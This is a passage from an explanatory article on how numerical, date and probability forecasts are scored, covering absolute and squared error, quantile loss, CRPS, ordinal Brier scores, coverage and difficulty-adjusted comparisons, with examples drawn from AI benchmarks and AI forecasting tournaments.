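| 2030 (median) | 5.3 years | 66.7 |
| 2034 (mean) | 6.7 years | 50.7 |

A forecaster can honestly summarize the same beliefs with either a mean or a median. The mean has a practical problem on questions about when an AI milestone will arrive, because some forecasters think it may never arrive. A forecaster who puts a 20% chance on "never" has no mean date but can still give a median.

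Absolute distance also misleads when the forecast is a probability, because it rewards reporting the median. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and we code it as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mean is 0.7 and the median is 1. Squared distance rewards a forecaster for reporting the mean, which is the probability, while absolute distance rewards reporting the median, which is always 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even.

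Absolute distance can rank an ignorant forecaster above an expert if the expert reports the mean, because the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process that generated the prices gave the true mean each day, while a pessimist said 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a mean absolute error of 0.96 and the statistician 0.97. The prices were so skewed that the median was less than half the mean, so the statistician's forecasts were too high to minimize absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an error of 0.86. On mean squared error, the statistician beat the pessimist by 5.07 to 7.61.

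Gneiting recommends that organisers either tell forecasters the score in advance or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that suits it. If organisers ask only for a "best prediction", one person may give a mean, another a median and a third the single most likely value. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it "incoherent" to judge people by absolute error when they have reported means, because they would have given a different number if they had known how they would be scored. The same criticism applies to a survey that asks AI researchers "when will this happen?" and then ranks them by how many years they were off.

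### Putting different units on one scale

Suppose an AI tournament asks for a company's revenue, a benchmark score and the year of some breakthrough, and a forecaster is off by $3 billion, 8 percentage points and 2 years. The average of 3, 8 and 2 is 4.3, which has no meaningful unit. If the revenue were written in millions of dollars, the average would rise to about 1,003 and the other two errors would barely affect it.

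Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping errors in different units separate. *Prompting for Policy* (2025), which compares a panel of simulated AI forecasters with human professionals, calculates a separate mean absolute error for each economic variable and forecast horizon. It also counts how often the AI panel came closer to the true value than the professionals' median. This count works across units, but it doesn't measure how much closer the better forecast was.

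Researchers have to rescale forecast errors before they can average them across questions. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) put numerical answers on a scale from 0% to 100%. It introduced Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting sites, for testing language models against human crowds. The crowd's final forecasts were off by 8.5 percentage points on average, the best model's by 19.5, and random guesses by 34.5. *AutoCast++* (2023), a later system tested on the same dataset, also used absolute error for numerical questions.

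With this kind of rescaling, the size of an error depends on the range of answers the question allows. An error of $5 is 10% of a $50 range but 1% of a $500 range. Zou and colleagues also combined all their questions into one score by adding the percentages correct on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, subtracting the numerical distance, and halving the result. The crowd scored 82.5 out of 100. The formula arbitrarily gives one point of numerical distance the same weight as one percentage point of correct true-or-false answers.

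Social scientists usually divide the error by a standard deviation, which measures how much an outcome varies from person to person. The Social Science Prediction Platform (2025), a website where people forecast the results of studies, divides both the prediction and the true value by the outcome's standard deviation at the start of the study, then averages the absolute differences. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a teaching programme will raise test scores by 10 points, but it raises them by 6. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 20, the forecaster is off by 0.2 standard deviations. A miss of $1,600 on a job scheme's effect on earnings would count the same if earnings had a standard deviation of $8,000. The platform ranks people on this measure only if they have made at least ten numerical forecasts with known results, across at least five studies.

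Absolute distance can't show whether people tend to miss in the same direction. A crowd that is always 10 points too low on AI benchmarks has the same mean distance as one that is 10 points too low half the time and 10 points too high the rest. Adding 10 points would correct the first crowd's forecasts, but researchers can detect that bias only if they keep the plus and minus signs of the errors. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts on the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results, and found that people overestimated the effects of treatments on average.

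Even when errors are in common units, the choice of average matters. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI systems the published plans of economics experiments, asked them to predict the results, and measured their errors in standard deviations. The table covers 862 forecasts from 21 papers and compares the newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a baseline that predicts the average effect found in the other papers.

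| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute distance | 0.053 | 0.082 | 35% |
| Mean absolute distance | 0.098 | 0.122 | 20% |
| Mean squared distance | 0.021 | 0.035 | 39% |

The model's mean distance is nearly twice its median distance because most misses were small and some were large. Vivalt reports that a few papers account for much of the squared error. The study asked the models for their mean prediction, so by Gneiting's argument squared distance is the matching score. The mean and median absolute distances are best read as descriptions of the errors.

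Errors in the results themselves are also easier to correct for with squared distance than with absolute distance. An experiment only estimates a treatment's effect, so even a forecast that matched the true effect would usually miss the published figure. Vivalt subtracts the square of each result's standard error from the squared distance, which leaves an average of about 0.015 for the questions with enough data.

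Standard deviations are harder to apply to AI because the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2027 is a single number, whereas pupils' test scores vary across a population. An alternative is to divide a forecaster's error by the error of a naive forecast, such as "no change from last year" or "the recent trend continues". A result below 1 means that the forecaster beat the naive forecast, which people often fail to do. In the tournaments that *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes, teams of social scientists predicted monthly trends such as those in political polarization and life satisfaction. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models, one of which assumed only that the next value would stay near the last.

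Questions about AI can also involve quantities that grow tenfold in a few years, such as the computing power used to train a system, and a single large number can then dominate the average. Dividing each error by the realised value gives a percentage error, but this favours low forecasts, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be 1,000% too high. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's. In three surveys published from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of business respondents nonetheless used percentage error.

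Taking logarithms first removes this bias. If a company has 1 million AI chips, forecasts of 2 million and 500,000 are both off by a factor of two, so both are 0.30 from the truth in base-10 logarithms, although their percentage errors are 100% and 50%. The best forecast is still the median, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes are above or below it. The method fails if the answer can be zero or negative, and it gives the same error for forecasting 20 chips when there are 10 as for forecasting 2 million when there are 1 million.

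### Getting the size right or the order right

Absolute distance measures how close forecasters came to the actual size of something, but some decisions depend only on how the options rank. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would try at a simple task under 15 arrangements, such as small payments or comparisons with other workers. The experts first saw the results of three other arrangements. All the forecasts were in the same units, so they didn't need rescaling.

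The experts' individual forecasts were off by 8% of the average score. Their mean forecast was off by 5% and beat 96% of the individuals. Averaging helped because some forecasts were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. This can't happen on yes-or-no questions. Undergraduates, MBA students and online workers all had larger absolute errors than the experts, and the online workers did much worse.

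DellaVigna and Pope then checked how well each group had ranked the 15 arrangements from least to most effective, using a correlation on which 1 means a perfect order. The experts no longer had an advantage on this measure. Individuals in all the groups averaged about 0.4, and the online workers' mean forecast reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts. The online workers had misjudged how much effort people would make overall, which made nearly all their numbers wrong but didn't affect the order. A manager could have relied on them to choose the best arrangement, but would have needed the experts to set a budget. Forecasts about AI have the same two uses. A government needs to know the order in which dangerous abilities will arrive to decide which to prepare for first, and it needs the dates to have its defences ready in time.

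## How are forecasts of numbers and dates scored when they come with uncertainty?

Suppose two people give 88% as their median forecast for the best score on an AI benchmark at year's end. One is fairly sure the result will be between 85% and 91%, while the other thinks it could be anywhere from 50% to 98%. Absolute distance gives them the same score whatever the result, because it uses only the median.

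Most questions about AI progress ask for a quantity or a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists several from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including scores on three benchmarks and the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone preparing for the outcome needs to know the width of the forecast's range as well as its middle.

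### Bins or quantiles

Organisers can ask forecasters to assign probabilities to set ranges of values, or to name the values that correspond to set probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, gives both versions of a question about the price of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In one version, people divide 100% among five bins: below 80, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. In the other, they give a quantile forecast, naming the values they think the price has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

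Organisers have to choose the bins before anyone forecasts, and a poor choice loses information. If the dollar had jumped to 200 roubles, a person who expected 96 and a person who expected 190 could both have put all their probability in the top bin and received the same score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that sensible bins may be impossible to set early in an epidemic, when counts vary enormously between places and weeks. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions, therefore asked teams for 23 quantiles. Bins are also hard to set for questions about AI companies' revenue or computing power, but easier for a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

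### The quantile loss

Let v be the forecast for the quantile with probability α, and let y be the result. The quantile loss, which many statisticians call the pinball loss, is:

> α × (y − v) if the result is at or above the forecast
>
> (1 − α) × (v − y) if the result is below the forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts a benchmark score at 70, 88 and 95 for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and the result is 80.9.

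| Quantile | Forecast | Distance from result | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 10.9 too low | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 88 | 7.1 too high | 0.5 | 3.55 |
| 90% | 95 | 14.1 too high | 0.1 | 1.41 |

At the median, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute distance. At the other quantiles, the weight depends on whether the forecast was too high or too low. If the result had been 60, the 10% forecast of 70 would have been 10 points too high, and the loss would have been 0.9 × 10 = 9. The weight is large because the forecaster had given a result below 70 only a 10% chance.

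These weights make it best to report each quantile honestly. Suppose a forecaster believes that the result has probability P of falling below v, and considers raising v by one small unit. If the result is above v, the loss falls by α. If it is below, the loss rises by 1 − α. The expected change is

> P(1 − α) − (1 − P)α = P − α

Raising the forecast improves the expected score while P, the chance of a result below the forecast, is less than the quantile level α, and worsens it once P is greater. The best forecast is therefore where P equals α. For the 10% quantile, this is the value with a 10% chance of a result below it.

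The two outer losses together also penalize wide ranges. In the example they add up to 2.50, a tenth of the 25 points between 70 and 95, and the total would be the same for any result inside that range. Each point a result falls outside the range adds 1 to the total, as much as ten extra points of width. Multiplying the total by ten gives what Bracher and colleagues call the interval score, which is the width of the range plus ten times the distance from the range to any result outside it. For a 90% range, the multiplier is twenty. A forecaster can always avoid misses by giving a huge range, but the extra width worsens the score on every question.

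### How the CRPS joins the two measures

Three quantiles are only a sketch of what someone believes. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution:

> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. The second term is 1 if the result was x or less, and 0 otherwise. For any threshold x, the expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score on the question "Will the result be x or less?" The integral adds up these scores over every threshold.

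For example, an AI system enters a contest with six problems. One forecaster gives it a 20% chance of solving three, a 50% chance of solving four and a 30% chance of solving five. Another predicts four, without giving probabilities. The system solves five.

| Will it solve ... | First forecaster's probability | Outcome | First forecaster's Brier score | Brier score for "four" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
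| 2 or fewer? | 0% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or fewer? | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 or fewer? | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1 |
| 5 or fewer? | 100% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| **CRPS** | | | **0.53** | **1** |

The person who said four was off by one problem and has a CRPS of 1. Someone who said three would have been completely wrong at two thresholds and scored 2. A single-number forecast scores 1 at each threshold between the forecast and the result and 0 everywhere else, so its CRPS equals its absolute distance. The CRPS is in the same units as the answer, in this case problems solved.

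The first forecaster scored better by admitting uncertainty, which would usually help. If that forecaster's probabilities were right, reporting them would give an expected CRPS of 0.37, compared with 0.50 for always forecasting four.

When the answer can take any value, researchers approximate the integral with many narrow steps. *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021), which tested a neural network that predicts rain, divided the possible rates of rainfall into 512 steps of 0.2 millimetres an hour. It then multiplied the Brier score at each step by 0.2 and added the results.

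The CRPS also equals twice the average quantile loss over all quantiles from 0% to 100%, which *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives from the same family of scores. Averaging over only a few quantiles approximates the CRPS. For the benchmark forecast of 70, 88 and 95, doubling the three losses and averaging them gives 4.03 points, while the absolute distance for the median alone is 7.1. Some papers include the doubling in the quantile loss itself, so published losses can differ by a factor of two, as Brier scores can.

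When a result falls far outside everyone's expectations, the CRPS and the logarithmic score can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second had a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first does better on the logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The second does better on a score based on quantiles, with 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because it was closer to 190. If the forecasts were of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second.

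It makes sense to reward forecasts for being close to the outcome when partial preparation helps. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast would do serious harm.

### Scoring a date before it arrives

A question about when something will happen can be broken into yes-or-no questions about whether it will happen by the end of each year. Organisers can score each of these when its year ends, without waiting for the event. For example, if an AI system first passes some test during 2029, they score the forecasts for earlier years against "no" and the forecast for 2029 against "yes".

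| Passed by the end of ... | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 2028 | 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| 2029 | 60% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.6525 |

At the end of 2028, B has a far better score, and a reader of the table might conclude that A was too excited about AI. A year later, A is ahead. The early scores were correct, but until an event happens, whoever gave it the lower probability always leads. Partial scores on AI milestones will therefore tend to favor people with long timelines until the milestones start to happen.

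A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that an event will never happen cannot give a date for the 90% quantile. Organisers can set a final year, such as 2100, and treat "never" as that year.

### Ordered bins and near misses

The plain Brier score for several options ignores their order. The ordinal Brier score accounts for order by using the same threshold questions as the CRPS, but only at the edges between bins. At each edge, organisers add up the probability a forecaster put below it and score that total as a yes-or-no forecast. They then average the scores across all the edges.

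Here are two forecasts of the benchmark result of 80.9, which falls in the fourth bin.

| | Below 60 | 60–70 | 70–80 | 80–90 | 90 or more | Plain Brier (0 to 2) | Ordinal Brier (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5% | 10% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 0.605 | 0.084 |
| D | 40% | 10% | 5% | 35% | 10% | 0.605 | 0.181 |

C and D both put 35% on the right bin, and the rest of their probabilities are the same numbers in a different order, so they get the same plain score. But C put 40% on the bin next to the right one, and D put 40% on the bin furthest below it. The difference between their ordinal scores comes entirely from the edges at 60 and 70. C put 15% below 70 and D put 50% there, so the score at the 70 edge is 0.15² = 0.0225 for C and 0.5² = 0.25 for D.

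The bin edges still make the scores somewhat arbitrary. A forecaster who was certain of 79 would have put all their probability in the 70–80 bin and scored 0.25, despite being off by only 1.9 points, while one who was certain of 89 would have scored a perfect 0 despite being off by 8.1 points.

Giving credit for near misses by counting probability on nearby bins can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. FluSight, a flu-forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used a logarithmic score that did this until its 2018/2019 edition. Bracher and colleagues note that this score wasn't proper. If a forecaster thinks three neighbouring bins are equally likely and one bin either side counts as correct, putting 100% on the middle bin guarantees a perfect score, while the honest forecast gets full credit only when the middle bin is right.

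### The S-score and questions in different units

Recent research on forecasting skill often reports an "S-score", which is another name for the quantile loss. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, credits Jose and Winkler (2009) with developing proper scores for quantiles. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Merkle, Petrov and colleagues used the S-score in a pilot study in which 170 people each forecast 15 quantities. They measured each person's accuracy by their average S-score.

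An S-score is in the units of its question, so an average over questions about petrol prices, incomes and percentages runs into the same trouble as an average of absolute distances. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, faced this with data from the Forecasting Proficiency Test, a test of forecasting ability. They divided each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's own past values:

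> Scaled error = (forecast − result) / standard deviation of past values

If a benchmark's past scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the forecaster who said 88 when the result was 80.9 was 0.71 standard deviations too high. The standard deviation comes from past scores, so organisers can set it before anyone forecasts, and dividing the S-score by it doesn't change which forecast is best to give.

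Dividing a forecast's error by the standard deviation of past values works less well for quantities that keep rising, as many measures of AI progress do. The series 50, 52, 50, 52, 50 and the series 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 both move by two points at every step, but the standard deviation of the second is nearly three times as large. A two-point error on the second series therefore counts about a third as much, even though a steady rise is no harder to predict than a regular alternation. A new benchmark poses a different problem because it has no past values from which to calculate a standard deviation.

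*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a set of 1,000 numerical questions for AI models, takes logarithms of the forecasts and the results before calculating the interval score. This stops questions with large answers from dominating the average, and the score remains proper. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests an AI forecasting system, compares competitors only within each question instead of averaging raw scores across questions.

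### Coverage as a separate check

An 80% range runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. A forecaster's coverage is the share of their ranges that contain the answer, which should be about 80% if they are well calibrated. The range of 70 to 95 contained the result of 80.9, so it counts as a hit, as it would have if the result had been 71.

Coverage is easy to interpret but useless as a score on its own, because a forecaster can reach 100% with ranges so wide that they can't miss. Setting a target of exactly 80% doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster could reach it by giving extremely wide ranges on four questions out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth.

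Researchers therefore look at coverage and an interval score together. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, published in April 2026, 11 AI models gave ranges that were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but none reached that coverage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%, so its ranges missed about twice as often as they should have. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same coverage, at 74.6% and 75.3%, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges and still covered only 68.0% of the answers. Coverage fell as the answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

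A good average quantile loss doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a paper on electricity demand, warns that the average gives more weight to quantiles near the middle than to those in the tails. In the benchmark example, the median's loss of 3.55 is larger than the other two losses combined. A forecaster with accurate medians can therefore get a good average loss even if their ranges are too narrow, and detecting this requires checking coverage.

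Like any test of calibration, that check needs many questions, and they should be independent of one another. Questions about AI often aren't independent, because one unexpectedly strong model can push the results on a dozen benchmarks above everyone's ranges in the same month. Those twelve misses would be closer to one mistake than to twelve, and all on the same side. Misses above and below the range are therefore worth counting separately, since a calibrated forecaster should see about 10% of outcomes fall on each side.

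### Which format gives better measurements?

Zhu and colleagues compared bins with quantiles using 1,147 people recruited online. Everyone answered sets of six questions in five surveys, and the first and last surveys used the same two sets with the formats swapped. The researchers scored the bins with the ordinal Brier score and the quantiles with the S-score.

Quantile forecasts measured people's skill much more consistently than bin forecasts did. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in people's accuracy in the other two with quantiles, but only 17% with bins. On a scale where 1 is the most consistent, the consistency of people's performance across the six questions in a set was between 0.54 and 0.76 for quantiles and between 0.06 and 0.56 for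 bins.

Simulations suggested two reasons why bins did worse. Skilled and unskilled forecasters got similar bin scores when a result was close to what people expected. If the result was far from what people expected, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on unlikely bins could get a perfect score.

The five values should rise from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, but some people entered them in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell. These mistakes may account for part of the format's advantage, because a person who misunderstands the instructions will probably do so on every question, and consistently terrible scores look like a reliable measurement of low skill.

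The study changed both the answer format and the scoring method, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the difference. A steadier measurement also doesn't mean that people forecast more accurately with quantiles. Zhu and colleagues recommend the quantile format mainly for spotting talented forecasters, and say that the instructions and question layout need to improve. A government that wants to know the chance of an AI system passing a particular danger threshold by 2028 may still be better off asking for that probability directly.

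## How can forecasters be compared fairly?

Forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the average forecaster scored 0.08. Forecaster B has a score of 0.20 on questions where the average was 0.25. A has the better raw score, but A did 0.02 worse than the average forecaster on the same questions, while B did 0.05 better. If equally skilled people answered both sets, B is probably the better forecaster.

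Brier scores can vary much more between questions than between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven AI models and attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the question clearly mattered far more than the model.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier scores by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that someone with an average score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p. For example, a person with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen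 her average whatever happens. A leaderboard of raw averages therefore rewards people for avoiding the uncertain questions on which forecasts are most useful.

### Standardising within each question

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average score on each question, as in the comparison of A and B. Many researchers also divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores on that question:

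> Standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − question's mean) / question's standard deviation

A score of −1 means the forecaster did one standard deviation better than average. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* used this method on 398 resolved questions. Skilled forecasters who saw both data charts and a statistical model's predictions averaged −0.62.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops a few questions with widely spread scores from deciding the ranking, but it can also reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose half the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and half gives it 15%. The crowd's Brier scores will have a standard deviation of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the same squared error counts nine times as much if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would get the best expected standardised score by saying about 1%. Subtracting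 the average without dividing avoids this problem, because one person's forecast doesn't change everyone else's scores.

For numerical questions, *Evolving with Open Worlds* divides each system's interval-based loss by the geometric mean of all the systems' losses on that question, then takes the natural logarithm. A system whose loss is half that mean gets −0.69, whether the answer is in dollars or in number of computer chips.

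All these methods compare forecasters with whoever else answered the same questions. If A's questions attracted experts and B's attracted beginners, A could be the better forecaster even if B has the better relative score.

### The difficulty-adjusted Brier score

ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered questions months or years apart. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that it originally ranked everyone by raw Brier scores, which worked while they all answered the same questions. It now estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores:

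> Adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty of all questions

If A's questions have a difficulty of 0.08, B's have a difficulty of 0.25, and the overall average is 0.165, A's adjusted score is 0.185 and B's is 0.115. Adding the average back puts the result on roughly the usual Brier scale. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that an individual adjusted score can be negative when a forecaster does much better than expected for a question of that difficulty.

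ForecastBench estimates question difficulty in two ways. For questions generated from datasets, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, it uses a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and a random error. It estimates both sets of numbers together, so it can allow for a question that attracted unusually good forecasters.

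Forecasters who share no questions can still be compared through others who overlap with both. Here is an invented example:

| | Brier score on 2024 questions | Brier score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.10 | |
| Older AI system | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer AI system | | 0.17 |

The older system scored 0.06 worse in 2026, so the statistical model estimates that the 2026 questions were 0.06 harder. It therefore predicts that the human panel would have scored 0.16 on them, slightly better than the newer system's 0.17. But if 0.02 of the older system's decline came from its knowledge going out of date, the questions were only 0.04 harder, and the panel's predicted score should be 0.14. The panel's lead would then be 0.03 instead of the estimated 0.01. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding AI models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the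 end of their training data.

Its comparison of superforecasters with recent AI systems depends on such links. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment objects that the comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head. It has a commercial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

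For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the main leaderboard uses the market's Brier score as the measure of difficulty. A forecaster who matched the market price on the day forecasts were due would get zero before the average was added back. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier. Copying that price would have given a slightly worse score, because the older prices had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer ones 0.077.

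Subtracting difficulty is fair only if a harder question raises everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.07. People who forecast more questions on which the market scored badly therefore tend to look better than they should. Dominus estimated that this distortion was less than 0.001 for the superforecasters' mix of questions. A single difficulty number also can't account for forecasters' different strengths. *All forecasters are not the same* found that some economic forecasters were relatively more accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones.

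The adjusted score also changes when the pool of questions changes. The superforecasters' Brier Index score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to a rise in the average difficulty added to everyone's score. Adjusted scores from different dates therefore can't be compared directly.

Even with these flaws, adjusting scores for question difficulty seems much better than not adjusting them. The Forecasting Research Institute simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known and measured how closely each scoring method reproduced that ranking. According to Dominus, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for the Peer score used by Metaculus, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The institute designed both the adjustment and the simulations, so an independent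 test would be stronger evidence.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus builds the comparison with other forecasters into the score itself. Its Peer score starts from the logarithmic score:

> Peer score = 100 × (forecaster's log score − average log score of the others)

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.69, and their Peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The Peer scores on a question always add to zero. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average.

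A head-to-head score applies the same calculation to two forecasters or two teams. In the example, the person who said 80% scores +29 against the person who said 60%. Metaculus uses this score to compare people with AI systems on questions that both answered, so it doesn't have to estimate how difficult the questions were.

How good a Peer score is depends on how strong the other forecasters are. The Metaculus community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, averages 12.9 against the site's users, which Metaculus calls a very good score. The same score would be less impressive in a contest among weak AI systems.

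Metaculus ranks contestants by the sum of their Peer scores and gives them zero for any question they skip. Picking easy questions brings no advantage, because the other forecasters will do well on those too. Summing the scores also stops people from winning on a few lucky answers. In a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters, the entries in 22nd and 24th place had averages good enough for the top five but had answered too few questions. The drawback is that the ranking partly measures how much time people have.

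### Item response models

Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different versions of an exam. Item response models, which psychologists developed for such tests, estimate each person's skill and each question's properties together. A common version for right-or-wrong answers is:

> Chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. If a question has difficulty 0 and a is 2, a person with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance of a right answer, and a person with a skill of −1 has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so the examiner learns much less about who is better.

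A probability forecast isn't simply right or wrong, so researchers measure its accuracy instead. *An IRT forecasting model* ties this measure to proper scoring rules. An item response model can give more weight to questions that skilled forecasters answer much better than unskilled forecasters do, whereas the fixed effects model assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) applied item response methods to two seasons of a geopolitical tournament.

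These models need a lot of data because they estimate several numbers for each question. Setti and colleagues checked whether the questions on their forecasting test kept the same properties after a month, and found them reasonably stable. But they had too few answers to reliably estimate the parameter a for each question, so they set it to 1 for all of them. Most AI tournaments have far fewer forecasters than an exam has pupils, and each question resolves only once.

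### When people forecast at different times

A person who forecasts the day before a question closes has seen more news than one who forecast months earlier. Daily averaging, described earlier, carries a person's last forecast forward until they change it. But if the average covers only the days when a person had an active forecast, people who start late still have an advantage.

GJ Open tries to correct this by subtracting each day's median score from the person's score, averaging the differences, and multiplying the result by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) tests this rule on a two-day question that resolves as yes. The table uses the 0-to-2 Brier scale, and lower is better in every column.

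| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Brier score | GJ Open's rule | Schuler's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.125 | −0.50 | 0.13 |
| Person 2 | No forecast | 75% | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Person 3 | 25% | 25% | 1.125 | +0.50 | 1.13 |
| Person 4 | No forecast | 25% | 1.125 | +0.25 | 1.49 |

The plain Brier score gives Persons 1 and 2 the same score, while GJ Open's rule rewards Person 1 for being right sooner. But GJ Open's rule also ranks Person 3 below Person 4, who made the same mistake with an extra day of information. Schuler and colleagues propose giving later errors more weight and assigning the worst possible score to any day without a forecast, which ranks the four people in the order the researchers wanted.

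The proposal heavily penalizes forecasters for days without a forecast. Someone who says 50% on both days scores 0.50 and easily beats Person 2, who waited a day and then gave a better forecast. The preferred ranking is also debatable, since anyone relying on Person 3 had a bad forecast for twice as long.

Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time before a person's first forecast. On the Peer scale, zero is an average performance, so starting early benefits people who expect to beat the average. Metaculus also uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecasts standing at one chosen moment. Late forecasters can copy the crowd, so Metaculus often hides the community forecast at the start of a tournament question.

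Researchers can also compare a forecast with other people's forecasts from around the same time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the 11 forecasts that different people made just before the one being scored, so late forecasters are compared with other late forecasters.

When a forecaster skips a question, organisers can leave it out, give a neutral score or fill in an answer. ForecastBench at first filled gaps with the crowd's forecast on market questions and 50% on dataset questions. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) admit in *ForecastBench* that the crowd's forecast might seem too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by copying it from the market websites. The leaderboard now fills every gap with 50% and excludes AI systems that answer less than 95% of the questions.

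### How much luck matters

A fair comparison can still favor the less accurate forecaster if there are too few questions. Aldous simulated 100-question contests in which two people answered every question. He measured each person's accuracy by the typical gap between their forecasts and the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real tournament.

| Better forecaster's typical error | Worse forecaster's typical error | Chance the better one wins |
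|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 73% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 77% |
| 10 points | 15 points | 78% |
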